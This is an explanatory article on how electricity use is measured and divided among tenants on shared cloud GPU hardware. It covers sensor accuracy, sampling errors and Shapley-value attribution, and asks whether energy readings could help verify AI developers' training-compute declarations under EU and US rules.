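# Attributing Energy Use to Workloads on Shared Cloud Hardware, and What It Shows About AI Compute

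## Shared cloud hardware and the counting of AI compute

Energy attribution in cloud computing means dividing the electricity a machine uses among the customers or workloads that ran on it. Cloud providers need these figures for costing and carbon reports, and the figures might also be useful in AI governance. The European Union and several US states attach legal duties to powerful AI models, which they identify largely by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers report that amount themselves. Because computation uses electricity, an outsider who knew how much electricity a model's training had used might be able to tell whether the developer's number is plausible. How well this works depends a good deal on the hardware and on who else was using it at the time.

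### Power, chips and operations

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time, measured in joules (one watt for one second) or kilowatt-hours. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025) recorded up to about 500 watts on an A100, a data-centre chip made by NVIDIA. An hour at that level uses half a kilowatt-hour, or 1.8 million joules. A job that draws less power can still use more energy if it runs longer.

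The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor with thousands of small cores that carry out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. GPUs were designed for computer graphics, but AI developers adopted them because AI models consist mostly of such arithmetic. A server is one computer, and an AI server typically holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network so that thousands of GPUs can work on one job.

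"Compute" usually means computation in bulk, and it is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP per second is a measure of speed, and NVIDIA's H100 chip has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a number format common in AI training.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them by passing data through the model repeatedly, and inference uses the model to produce an answer. Between the two comes fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. It usually takes much less energy than the original training, though not a negligible amount. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) cites a measurement of 7,571 kilowatt-hours for fine-tuning the model Bloomz-7B, about 15% of the 51,686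 kilowatt-hours used for its original training.

### How customers buy AI compute

A tenant is a customer whose work runs on a cloud provider's hardware, which other customers may share. How much is shared depends on what the tenant has bought.

| What the customer buys | Customers on one GPU | What other customers may share |
|---|---|---|
| A whole cluster | One | The building's cooling and power supply |
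| A whole server | One | The network, cooling and power supply |
| A whole GPU | One | The server's processors, memory and fans |
| A GPU partition | Up to seven on an A100 | The chip, in separate slices |
| A time-shared GPU | Two or more, usually in turns | The whole chip, moment by moment |
| Requests to a hosted model | Often dozens at the same instant | The chip, the model on it and the same matrix multiplications |

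NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) technology divides a chip into partitions. On an A100, it cuts the computing cores into seven slices and the memory into eight, and the provider combines these into partitions of various sizes. The smallest has a seventh of the cores and an eighth of the memory. Time-slicing switches the whole chip rapidly from one job to the next, while NVIDIA's multi-process service lets several programs use the cores at the same time. Vamja and colleagues note that, of these methods, only MIG fully isolates the users' memory and performance from one another. However, an A100 in MIG mode reports how busy each partition is but reports power only for the whole chip, so any figure for one partition's energy is an estimate.

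Customers of a hosted model share hardware even more closely. They send text and receive text back, and the operator's software combines many customers' requests into a batch that the GPU processes together, so no part of the chip or period of its time belongs to a single customer. The word "tenant" also becomes ambiguous. An AI company that rents a cluster and sells access to its model is a single tenant to the cloud provider, but thousands of its users share every chip, so the same GPU can be counted as dedicated to the company or as shared among its users.

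Large training runs fall almost entirely in the table's first row. At half its peak speed, an H100 needs about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Ten thousand H100s need a little over three weeks. Nobody does a run of that size on rented sevenths of a chip. Training therefore rarely requires dividing one chip's power among unrelated customers, though it presents other difficulties. For inference, that division is often the main problem.

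### Why governments count training compute

A regulator who wants to single out the most capable models, ideally before their release, has few things to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for choosing training compute. First, it tracks capability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its performance. Second, developers can estimate it before training starts. Third, it tracks cost, which keeps the regulatory burden on companies with large budgets. Fourth, outsiders can in principle check it, since a compute provider might verify usage without seeing the developer's code or data. Power measurements would have to allow the same kind of outside check.

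The proxy is rough and getting rougher, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Newer models also gain much of their ability from long reasoning when they are used, which a count of training operations does not include, and from training data that other models generate. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best measure available before deployment, and would use it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

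Over time, a fixed compute threshold can cover many more models or miss some it is meant to catch. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, far more than a list of 10 or 20. But efficiency gains can keep capable models below a threshold. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that would rely on compute verification,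 since smaller clusters, which nobody monitors, might then be enough to train dangerous models. The comment is a quick reaction rather than an analysis, but its general concern seems right, because training a frontier model is easier to overlook when it takes less compute.

### The European rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has the most detailed compute rules now in force. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider may contest this presumption but must notify the Commission either way. Unless the challenge succeeds, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

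A wider duty also covers providers of general-purpose models below that line. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, their technical documentation must include the computational resources used in training (such as the number of operations), the training time, and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider who does not know the energy consumption may base it on the computational resources. This concession is sensible for small developers, but it removes much of the energy figure's value as a check on the compute figure. Only a measured energy figure can serve as separate evidence, because one calculated from the compute figure will agree with it whether or not the compute figure is right.

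The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to arrive at the number of operations. The European Commission (2025) allows any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips N, the duration L in seconds, the peak speed H of each chip and the average utilisation U, the share of that peak which the chips actually reached:

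C = N × L × H × U

For a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time, at an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture-based method starts from the model. For the common type of language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data, so that

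C ≈ 6 × P × D

with P for the parameters and D for the tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Given the 30% margin, a provider who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An estimate from power readings with a similar error would be about as precise as the legal standard for the developer's own figure. Neither could show whether a model this close to the threshold had crossed it.

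The compute that the guidelines count also differs from the compute that uses electricity. Providers must include the operations spent on generating private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. They need not include safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers, or calculations repeated to save memory. All of these use electricity, so even a perfect energy reading for a cluster would have to be divided between work that counts and work that does not. Since generating synthetic data is a form of inference, some of what the law calls training compute may have run on hardware that looks, from outside, like an ordinary inference service. The guidelines also count every operation equally, although the energy per operation varies with the number format.

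These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that its power to enforce them, through its AI Office, began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It prefers to begin with technical dialogues and use these powers only when talking is not enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests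 for information*. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, rolled back nothing already in force.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the guidelines as not legally binding, though they reflect the Commission's reading of the Act and will guide enforcement. myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5* reproduces a clause that allows the Commission to adopt binding methods for measuring the compute and energy in Annex XI, so that the documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". Preparatory work on energy measurement is under way, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study that covers both training and inference and may lead to an energy label for AI. Annex XI refers only to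 the energy consumption "of the model", without separating training from inference.

### The American rules

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same threshold to define "controlled models". The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

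California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, keeps the threshold and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, so a model can pass the threshold after its first release. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, and all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise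 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, then, compute mainly determines which developers the law covers, and an inspector would have no declared energy figure to compare with a meter reading.

### From a power reading to a declaration

In both places the regulator starts from what the developer has said about itself. In November 2026 several civil society groups asked EU leaders to change this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter, which argues that the EU should build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use. Power readings could contribute to that only if three questions were answered, each with its own sources of error.

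Measuring a workload's energy use on a dedicated cluster requires metering the hardware and deciding whether to include overhead such as cooling. On a shared chip, someone must also divide one reading among several users, and the sensor [may be inaccurate](#).

A workload's energy use alone does not determine how many operations it ran, because joules do not convert into FLOP at a fixed rate. The rate depends on the chip, its clock speed, the number format and even the data being processed. A chip that is waiting for data from memory or the network also uses energy while computing little.

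*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the question of whether a developer's declaration is true and complete into two tasks. The first is checking that the declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are, and the second is checking that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Good measurements at one site help with the first task but may not help with the second. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations evenly between two clusters and declares only one of them. Perfect readings at that cluster would confirm a declaration of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, even though the declaration would be false.

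## What a power reading measures

A meter can sit at any of several points between the power grid and a chip, and each point gives a different figure for the same workload. Electricity enters a data centre through a high-voltage utility connection. Transformers and backup batteries feed power distribution units in the racks, which are in effect large metered power strips. Each server's power supplies then convert the electricity to low-voltage direct current, and regulators beside the chips lower the voltage again. Every conversion loses some energy as heat, so a meter nearer the grid reads higher than one nearer the chip.

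| Meter | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facility meter | Everything on the site, including cooling and conversion losses | Nothing on the site |
| Rack power unit | The servers plugged into it, with their fans and power supplies | The building's cooling and earlier losses |
| Server controller | One server's total, often with separate figures for processors, memory and fans | Everything outside that server |
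| Processor counter (RAPL) | The processor and, on some models, its memory | GPUs, storage, network cards, fans, power-supply losses |
| GPU sensor (NVML) | One GPU board, including its memory | The rest of the server |
| External probe | Whatever runs off the cables it is attached to | Anything fed by other cables |

RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) is the built-in interface for reading the energy use of Intel and some AMD processors. NVML (the NVIDIA Management Library) reads the sensors on NVIDIA's GPUs, and nvidia-smi is a command-line program built on it.

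RAPL and NVML are the easiest of these to use because they need no extra equipment, but they miss much of the power a server draws. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents running on a server with two NVIDIA GPUs, subtracts the GPU, processor and memory readings from the server controller's total. The remainder covers fans, storage, the circuit board, and losses in the power supplies and regulators. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, made a similar subtraction on a server with four H100s. The remainder was 783 watts at idle and 941 watts when a test program loaded the server's processors and memory.

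Wiring can also cause a power reading to include or omit equipment unexpectedly. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test cluster where two of the four accelerators in each server share power lines with network cards. The readings for those two are about 30 watts too high unless the cards' power is subtracted.

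### Measured and modelled values

Some of these figures are measurements and others are estimates from a model. A modern GPU board measures current by passing it through a resistor of known resistance and reading the small voltage across it. Multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. A model instead counts events on the chip, such as executed instructions, and multiplies each count by an assumed energy per event.

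*Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) reports that Intel's RAPL estimated energy use with a model when it was introduced in 2011 and switched to measurement with the Haswell processors, while AMD's version still relies on a model. Raffin and Trystram (2024), in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, note that software reads the two versions in much the same way, so a user may not notice whether a figure is measured or modeled.

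RAPL divides a processor into "domains". The domain for the whole package includes the one for the cores, so adding their readings counts the cores twice. Some Intel processors also have a separate domain for memory, while AMD's first four Zen generations have only the package and core domains. On the laptops that Raffin and Trystram tested, readings from another domain, psys, matched those from a meter at the wall socket, but what that domain covers depends on the manufacturer.

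Software tools also make their own assumptions. Code Carbon, a popular program for estimating emissions, adds 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory to the NVML and RAPL readings. For Kocher and colleagues' server, which has 2,000 gigabytes, this allowance came to 750 watts, although the memory drew only about 12. The total was still 10.3% below the outside meter's reading because the tool leaves out fans, power supplies and other parts. The two errors largely cancelled out on this server, but they might not on one with less memory.

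### Power readings and energy counters

An instantaneous power reading gives the draw at close to a single moment, and an average reading gives the mean over a period such as the last second. A cumulative energy counter works like a household electricity meter. It adds up joules continuously, and the energy of a job is the difference between the readings at its end and its start. Dividing that difference by the elapsed time gives the average power:

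P = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Reading an energy counter infrequently loses detail but, in principle, no energy. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, monitored 208 H100s for four weeks by reading each chip's counter once a minute. Sampling instantaneous power at the same rate would have missed almost everything between readings.

Counters can also cause errors when they return to zero. RAPL's counters update about every millisecond, according to *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026), but the register is so small that it returns to zero after about a minute of heavy load. The processor doesn't signal when this happens, so software has to read the register more often than it overflows, and add back the full range whenever a reading is lower than the one before. Raffin and Trystram found that many tools handled this incorrectly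 and that some had not been fixed. *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's counter resets when the GPU driver reloads.

*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's data-centre cards have the counter, including server cards of the recent Blackwell generation, but that its workstation and consumer cards generally do not. The nvidia-smi field list had suggested that the Blackwell server cards lacked the counter, but a direct NVML query showed that they have it.

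### How sampling error arises

NVIDIA's recent GPUs update their power reading about ten times a second, but a chip's activity can change within a millisecond. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, investigated what the readings cover by switching more than 70 GPUs, of over 25 models, between high and low power at precise intervals. For the cards they had physical access to, they also used a probe attached to the power supply to take 5,000 readings a second.

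On the A100, each reading averaged the power drawn during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so power use during the other three quarters of the running time did not affect the result.

Suppose an A100 alternates between 400 watts for 50 milliseconds and 100 watts for the next 50, so its true average is 250 watts. The sensor measures power for 25 milliseconds out of every 100, so its window falls at the same point in each cycle. Every reading is 400 watts if the window falls in the high half, making the energy figure 60% too high, or 100 watts if it falls in the low half, making the figure 60% too low. The user cannot choose where the window falls because the sensor's cycle starts when the machine boots. Polling the sensor more often does not help because the software gets the same stored value again.

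Real timings drift a little, which reduces the effect. When Yang and colleagues ran a load with a 100-millisecond cycle on an A100, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. They reduced this to below 5% by inserting a few 25-millisecond pauses, so that the window fell on different parts of the cycle. A load with a 25-millisecond cycle did not have this problem, because every window contained one whole cycle.

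A slow average also shifts some of a short job's energy into readings taken after the job ends. The H100's default reading is the mean of the past second. If the chip idles at 100 watts and then runs a half-second job at 600 watts, the job uses 300 joules, but the average climbs gradually and reaches only 350 watts by the end of the job. Adding up the readings taken during the job gives about 112 joules, 63% less than the true figure. The missing energy appears in the next second's readings, so on a shared machine the next customer's job would seem to have used it.

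These errors also occurred with ordinary software. Yang and colleagues ran nine programs, including matrix multiplication, image compression and the language model BERT, on an RTX 3090 and an A100. When they ran each program once and used the nvidia-smi readings uncorrected, the average error was 39%. They then repeated each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserted pauses where the sensor had gaps, ran four separate trials, and discarded the readings from the initial rise, which reduced the error to about 5%.

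### What newer drivers and chips changed

Later drivers and chips changed the sampling but did not consistently improve it. The older V100 measured half the time, 10 milliseconds in every 20. The A100 measured a quarter of the time under every driver that Yang and colleagues tried. The H100 also offers an "instant" reading, but this again covers 25 milliseconds in every 100. On most other cards of the A100's generation, the default reading was a one-second average until March 2023, became a 100-millisecond average in driver version 530, and then went back to one second, with the 100-millisecond average as a new option. A driver update alone may therefore make two power logs from the same card differ.

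Readings were worse on the GH200, which puts a processor and a GPU in one package. Its sensors covered 20 milliseconds of GPU activity and 10 milliseconds of processor activity in every 100. The option labelled instantaneous GPU power also included the processor's power, and probably the memory's.

Many recent studies use NVIDIA's energy counter instead of power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) does so because one-second averages cannot separate short phases of inference. But it is not clear that the counter accounts for energy used between sensor samples. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* calls it "exact for the purpose", whereas *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) warns that the GPU sensor samples intermittently, so it compares results only on the same machine.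 The warning seems sensible, since the counter can add up only what its sensor measures.

*MelT* (2026) found that the counter agreed to within 1.0% with an estimate from sampled power when the same calculation ran repeatedly. This is reassuring for steady work, but both figures come from the same board, so if its sensor reads 5% low, both will be 5% low.

A hot chip also draws more power for the same work. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy of AI training, repeats each short piece of work for five seconds to get a reliable measurement, then lets the GPU cool for five seconds before starting the next.

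### Comparisons with outside meters

Detecting a sensor's calibration error requires an independent instrument. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), external meters can be more accurate than built-in sensors but do not scale easily to large clusters. Most of the evidence on calibration error therefore comes from a few machines.

Kocher and colleagues connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of their four-H100 server and trained 500 small image-recognition models on one of the GPUs. Over single epochs (one pass through the training data, about 12 seconds), energy figures from nvidia-smi had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter. In 39% of epochs, nvidia-smi returned ten samples or fewer when it should have returned more than a hundred. Calling NVML directly raised the correlation to 0.99, so the fault was in how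 the software collected the readings.

Over complete training runs, nvidia-smi's correlation with the meter also reached 0.99. A sensor can be biased and still correlate perfectly with the true values, as it would if it always read 10% low. The median full run used 67 watt-hours, and nvidia-smi read a median of 8.3 watt-hours below the meter, about 12%. With all four GPUs in use, the shortfall was 12.2 watt-hours out of 132, about 9%.

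Some of that shortfall may come from the comparison itself. The meter measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues calculated the GPU's share by subtracting the processor and memory readings and a fixed 811 watts for everything else. One GPU drew between 146 and 305 watts in these tests, so if everything else drew 20 to 40 watts more than 811, that would explain the whole 12%. Their own idle and stress tests had produced estimates for everything else that differed by 158 watts.

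A probe on the card's own supply avoids this subtraction. In *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) built one from less than €100 of components. It takes 20,000 readings a second, with a worst-case error of about 5 watts on each cable. They compared it with the built-in sensors of two workstation cards during a job of roughly two seconds. On NVIDIA's RTX 4000 Ada, the instantaneous reading matched the probe's reasonably well but missed short dips in power, and the averaged reading was useless for a job that short. The sensor on AMD's W7700 matched the probe closely.

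McDaniel and colleagues studied AMD's data-centre chips on a much larger scale, using 512 MI250X GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer and 480 MI300A chips in the test cluster. The chips' energy counters update every millisecond, and power calculated from them responded within milliseconds to a jump from idle to full load, while the averaged power reading on the MI250X took a few seconds. The calculated power was about 9% below the reading from the supercomputer's own sensors on the server board. Those sensors sit before a large voltage step-down that is expected to lose 5 to 10% of the energy, so both readings could be accurate for different points in the circuit. In product testing, the board sensors had been accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on the test cluster, but this comparison did not include a separate outside meter.

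Raffin and Trystram did not retest RAPL's accuracy for processors because they considered earlier work to have validated it well enough. More recently, Huo (2026), in *Tooling the Tools*, put sensors on the cables between the power supply and the components and found that RAPL read 20 to 30% low across several processor generations. Even when the processor was doing most of the work, RAPL accounted for only about 60% of the power at the wall. *Tooling More Tools* (2026), a later set of slides, adds that the bias depends on the processor's generation and architecture and on the instructions it runs, so no single factor can correct it.

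These slides are from a project in progress and don't include the processor models. Part of the difference is probably conversion loss between Huo's sensors and the chip, as on Frontier, though a loss of 5 to 10% would not explain a difference of 20 to 30%. The discrepancy matters most on ordinary cloud servers, where the processor does most of the computing, and less on AI servers, where GPUs use far more of the energy.

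### Rated power, real power and the whole building

Outsiders who have no readings often estimate the energy used in a training run by multiplying the server's rated power by the length of the run. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) compared rated and measured power for a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer rated the server at 10.2 kilowatts, but it peaked at about 8.4, both when training a model based on Llama2-13b and in a stress test of its GPUs and processors. The readings came from the rack power unit at one-minute intervals, so there may have been higher peaks that lasted only seconds.

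| Workload | Median power (kW) | Duration (hours) | Measured energy (kWh) | Rated power × time (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | – | – | – |
| Image model, small batches | 4.68 | 26.8 | 123 | 273 |
| Image model, large batches | 6.26 | 5.3 | 30 | 54 |
| Llama2-13b-based model | 7.92 | 8.0 | 62 | 82 |

The rating would have overstated the language model's energy use by about a third and the small-batch image model run's by more than a factor of two. Both image model runs made the same number of passes through the data, but the small-batch run kept the GPUs only 36% busy on average and used four times as much total energy as the other run.

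Supercomputers that serve many users can fall even further below their ratings. Each server in Argonne National Laboratory's Polaris has four A100s and can draw about 2,200 watts at the rack, including up to 1,600 for the GPUs. Cornelius, Cross and colleagues analysed a year of Polaris records in *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) and found that the four GPUs in a server together averaged only about 400 watts. Half of that was idle power, which the chips draw even when they are doing no work. Polaris runs many kinds of scientific jobs, so a large AI training run should come much closer to the Brookhaven figures.

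The last step is from the servers to the building. Data-centre operators express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. At that ratio, the 8.4 kilowatts drawn by the Brookhaven server would correspond to about 13.3 kilowatts at the utility connection. Its eight GPUs, rated at 700 watts each, could have accounted for up to 5.6 kilowatts of that. A facility reading and a developer's GPU total could therefore differ by more than a factor of two even if both were correct.

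An average PUE is a poor guide to a particular site. If the real ratio were 1.2, dividing the facility's energy by 1.58 would understate the computing equipment's share by 24%. The ratio also depends on the cooling design. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, while pumps and chillers outside it count as overhead, so replacing fans with liquid cooling changes the server's reading even if the chips do the same work. At Brookhaven, the cooling unit on the rack door ran from a different power unit in the same rack, so the server's reading excluded it, but a total for the whole rack would have included it.

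### Random error and bias in a month-long run

Random errors that make a measurement of a half-second job unreliable matter little over a month. An H100 that averages 600 watts for 30 days uses 432 kilowatt-hours. If each minute's energy figure has a random error of 30%, as in the worst of Yang and colleagues' A100 tests, and the errors are independent, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. A month has 43,200 minutes, so the error in the total is 30% divided by the square root of 43,200, which is about 0.14%, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours. If each error lasted a full hour, the error in the total would still be only 1.1%.

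The times when a sensor measures may not be independent of what the workload is doing. Training repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, and if each step took exactly 100 milliseconds, a sensor that measures only part of the time could keep measuring the same part of the step. Steps usually vary slightly in length, so over a month the measurement window should fall on different parts of the step.

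Calibration bias does not shrink with more readings. A sensor that reads 5% low will miss about 22 of the 432 kilowatt-hours. NVIDIA's documentation gives the accuracy as plus or minus 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the load, at around 5%, or 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts. Their A100 still read 5.4% low after they had corrected every timing problem. Their probe did not cover one minor supply line, which can carry up to 10 watts, so the true shortfall may have been slightly larger.

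Across a large cluster, some of this bias also averages out. Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model or manufacturer and attributed the error mostly to small differences between resistors. If 10,000 chips had independent errors of 5%, the error in their total would be about 0.05%. A bias that the chips share would remain, such as one caused by every sensor sitting on the far side of the same lossy voltage converter. Comparing a sample of the chips with an external probe would reveal the shared bias and allow a correction. When Yang and colleagues corrected individual cards this way, the remaining error was close to zero. Even uncorrected, a shared bias of 5 or 10% would be well below the 30% margin that the European Commission allows for estimates of training compute.

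## What counts as one tenant's share

Even a perfectly accurate power reading for a shared chip gives only the total. Dividing that total among the tenants requires a rule, and reasonable rules can give answers that differ by a factor of two, partly because workloads that run together often draw less power than the sum of what each draws alone.

### When power does not add up

Power is additive if the active power (power above idle) of workloads running together equals the sum of their active power when each runs alone. Suppose a GPU idles at 85 watts, about what Vamja and colleagues measured on an A100. The other numbers here are invented. The GPU draws 180 watts when it runs only tenant A's work, 260 when it runs only tenant B's, and 300 when it runs both. Subtracting idle power leaves 95 watts for A alone, 175 for B alone, and 215 for both together. The stand-alone figures sum to 270 watts,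 55 more than the active power when both run together.

Such a gap can arise when workloads share a part that only has to be switched on once. *Rethink Energy Accounting with Cooperative Game Theory* (Dong, Lan and Zhong, 2014) gives the example of a phone's network interface. Waking it takes a lot of energy, but a second app that transfers data while it is awake adds little. A gap can also arise when a chip near its power limit lowers its clock speed, because each workload then runs more slowly and draws less power. Vamja and colleagues found a gap of this kind between two GPU workloads.

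The gap is much larger when a GPU processes language model requests in a batch. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 8,532 joules of active energy for eight requests served one at a time, and 1,989 joules for the same eight served together.

### Five rules for active power

Suppose tenant A rents two of the GPU's seven slices, tenant B rents three, and the other two are empty. A's job keeps 10% of the chip's cores busy and B's keeps 40%. In the table, P is the active power when all tenants are running, P(i) when only tenant i is running, and P(without i) when all tenants except i are running.

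| Rule | Tenant i's share | A (W) | B (W) | Sum (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved size | P × i's slices ÷ all rented slices | 86 | 129 | 215 |
| Utilisation | P × i's utilisation ÷ total utilisation | 43 | 172 | 215 |
| Stand-alone draw | P(i) | 95 | 175 | 270 |
| Extra draw | P − P(without i) | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Shapley value | Average extra draw over every order of arrival | 67.5 | 147.5 | 215 |

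Dividing energy by reserved size is easiest, since the provider already knows what it rented out, but it ignores what the tenants did. Dividing it by utilisation reflects their activity, but only the activity that the chosen counter records. If tenant A's job mostly moves data in and out of memory, dividing by busy cores will assign it too little energy.

The stand-alone draws add up to 55 watts more than the meter reading, and the extra draws add up to 55 watts less. A provider can scale either set to match the meter. Scaling the stand-alone draws gives A 75.6 watts and B 139.4, while scaling the extra draws gives A 53.75 and B 161.25. Even with accurate sensor readings, A's share ranges from 43 to 86 watts among the rules that match the meter.

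The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages over the orders in which the tenants might have arrived. If A comes first, it adds 95 watts and B then adds 120. If B comes first, it adds 175 and A adds 40. A's average is (95 + 40) ÷ 2 = 67.5 watts, and B's is (175 + 120) ÷ 2 = 147.5. With two tenants, this amounts to splitting the 55-watt saving equally. For n tenants, the formula is

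φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ P(S and i) − P(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other tenants, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of tenants in S. The factorials give the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the tenants in S come before tenant i.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must sum to the total (efficiency), and two tenants who would add the same power to every group must get equal shares (symmetry). A tenant who adds no power to any group must get nothing (null player). A tenant's shares for separate periods must add up to its share for the whole period (linearity, which some papers call additivity).

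By the 1970s, economists were using the Shapley value to divide airport costs among airlines. *System energy consumption is a multi-player game* (Dong, Lan and Zhong, 2012) proposed using it to divide a computer's energy use among its programs, and a 2014 paper by the same researchers tested an approximation on a phone-like device. Later researchers applied it to data centres and then to carbon accounting. *Towards Game-Theoretic Approaches to Attributing Carbon in Cloud Data Centers* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2024) applied it to six workloads on one server, and some of their carbon figures differed by up to 43% from those of a simpler energy-based method.

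The main obstacle to computing Shapley values is the number of possible groups, which doubles with each added tenant. Luo and colleagues replayed all 255 possible groups of eight requests on real GPUs. Compared with the resulting Shapley values, splitting a batch's energy in proportion to each request's token count assigned about 22% of it to the wrong requests. Splitting it in proportion to what each request draws when run alone misassigned about 8%. A provider could not replay every group for its live traffic, because it would have to rerun its customers' work hundreds of times. *FaasMeter* (2024), which describes an energy-accounting system for short programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, calls the Shapley value the "gold-standard" but uses an approximation.

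### Idle power and the tenant who does nothing

Suppose tenant C now rents the two empty slices and runs nothing on them. The chip still draws 300 watts, including 85 watts of idle power.

| Rule for idle power | A (W) | B (W) | C (W) | Provider (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By size, among partitions with jobs | 34 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| By size, among all rented partitions | 24.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 0 |
| Equally, among active tenants | 42.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
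| Not charged to tenants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Vamja and colleagues use the top rule, which assigns C no power for capacity that nobody else can use. If the provider counted C's slices and also divided active power by reserved size, it would assign C another 61 watts for A's and B's work. *FaasMeter* divides idle power equally among active programs. Its developers concede that this may seem "excessive and unfair", so they report idle power separately. Luo and colleagues subtract idle power and assign it to no request, because it does not depend on which requests run.

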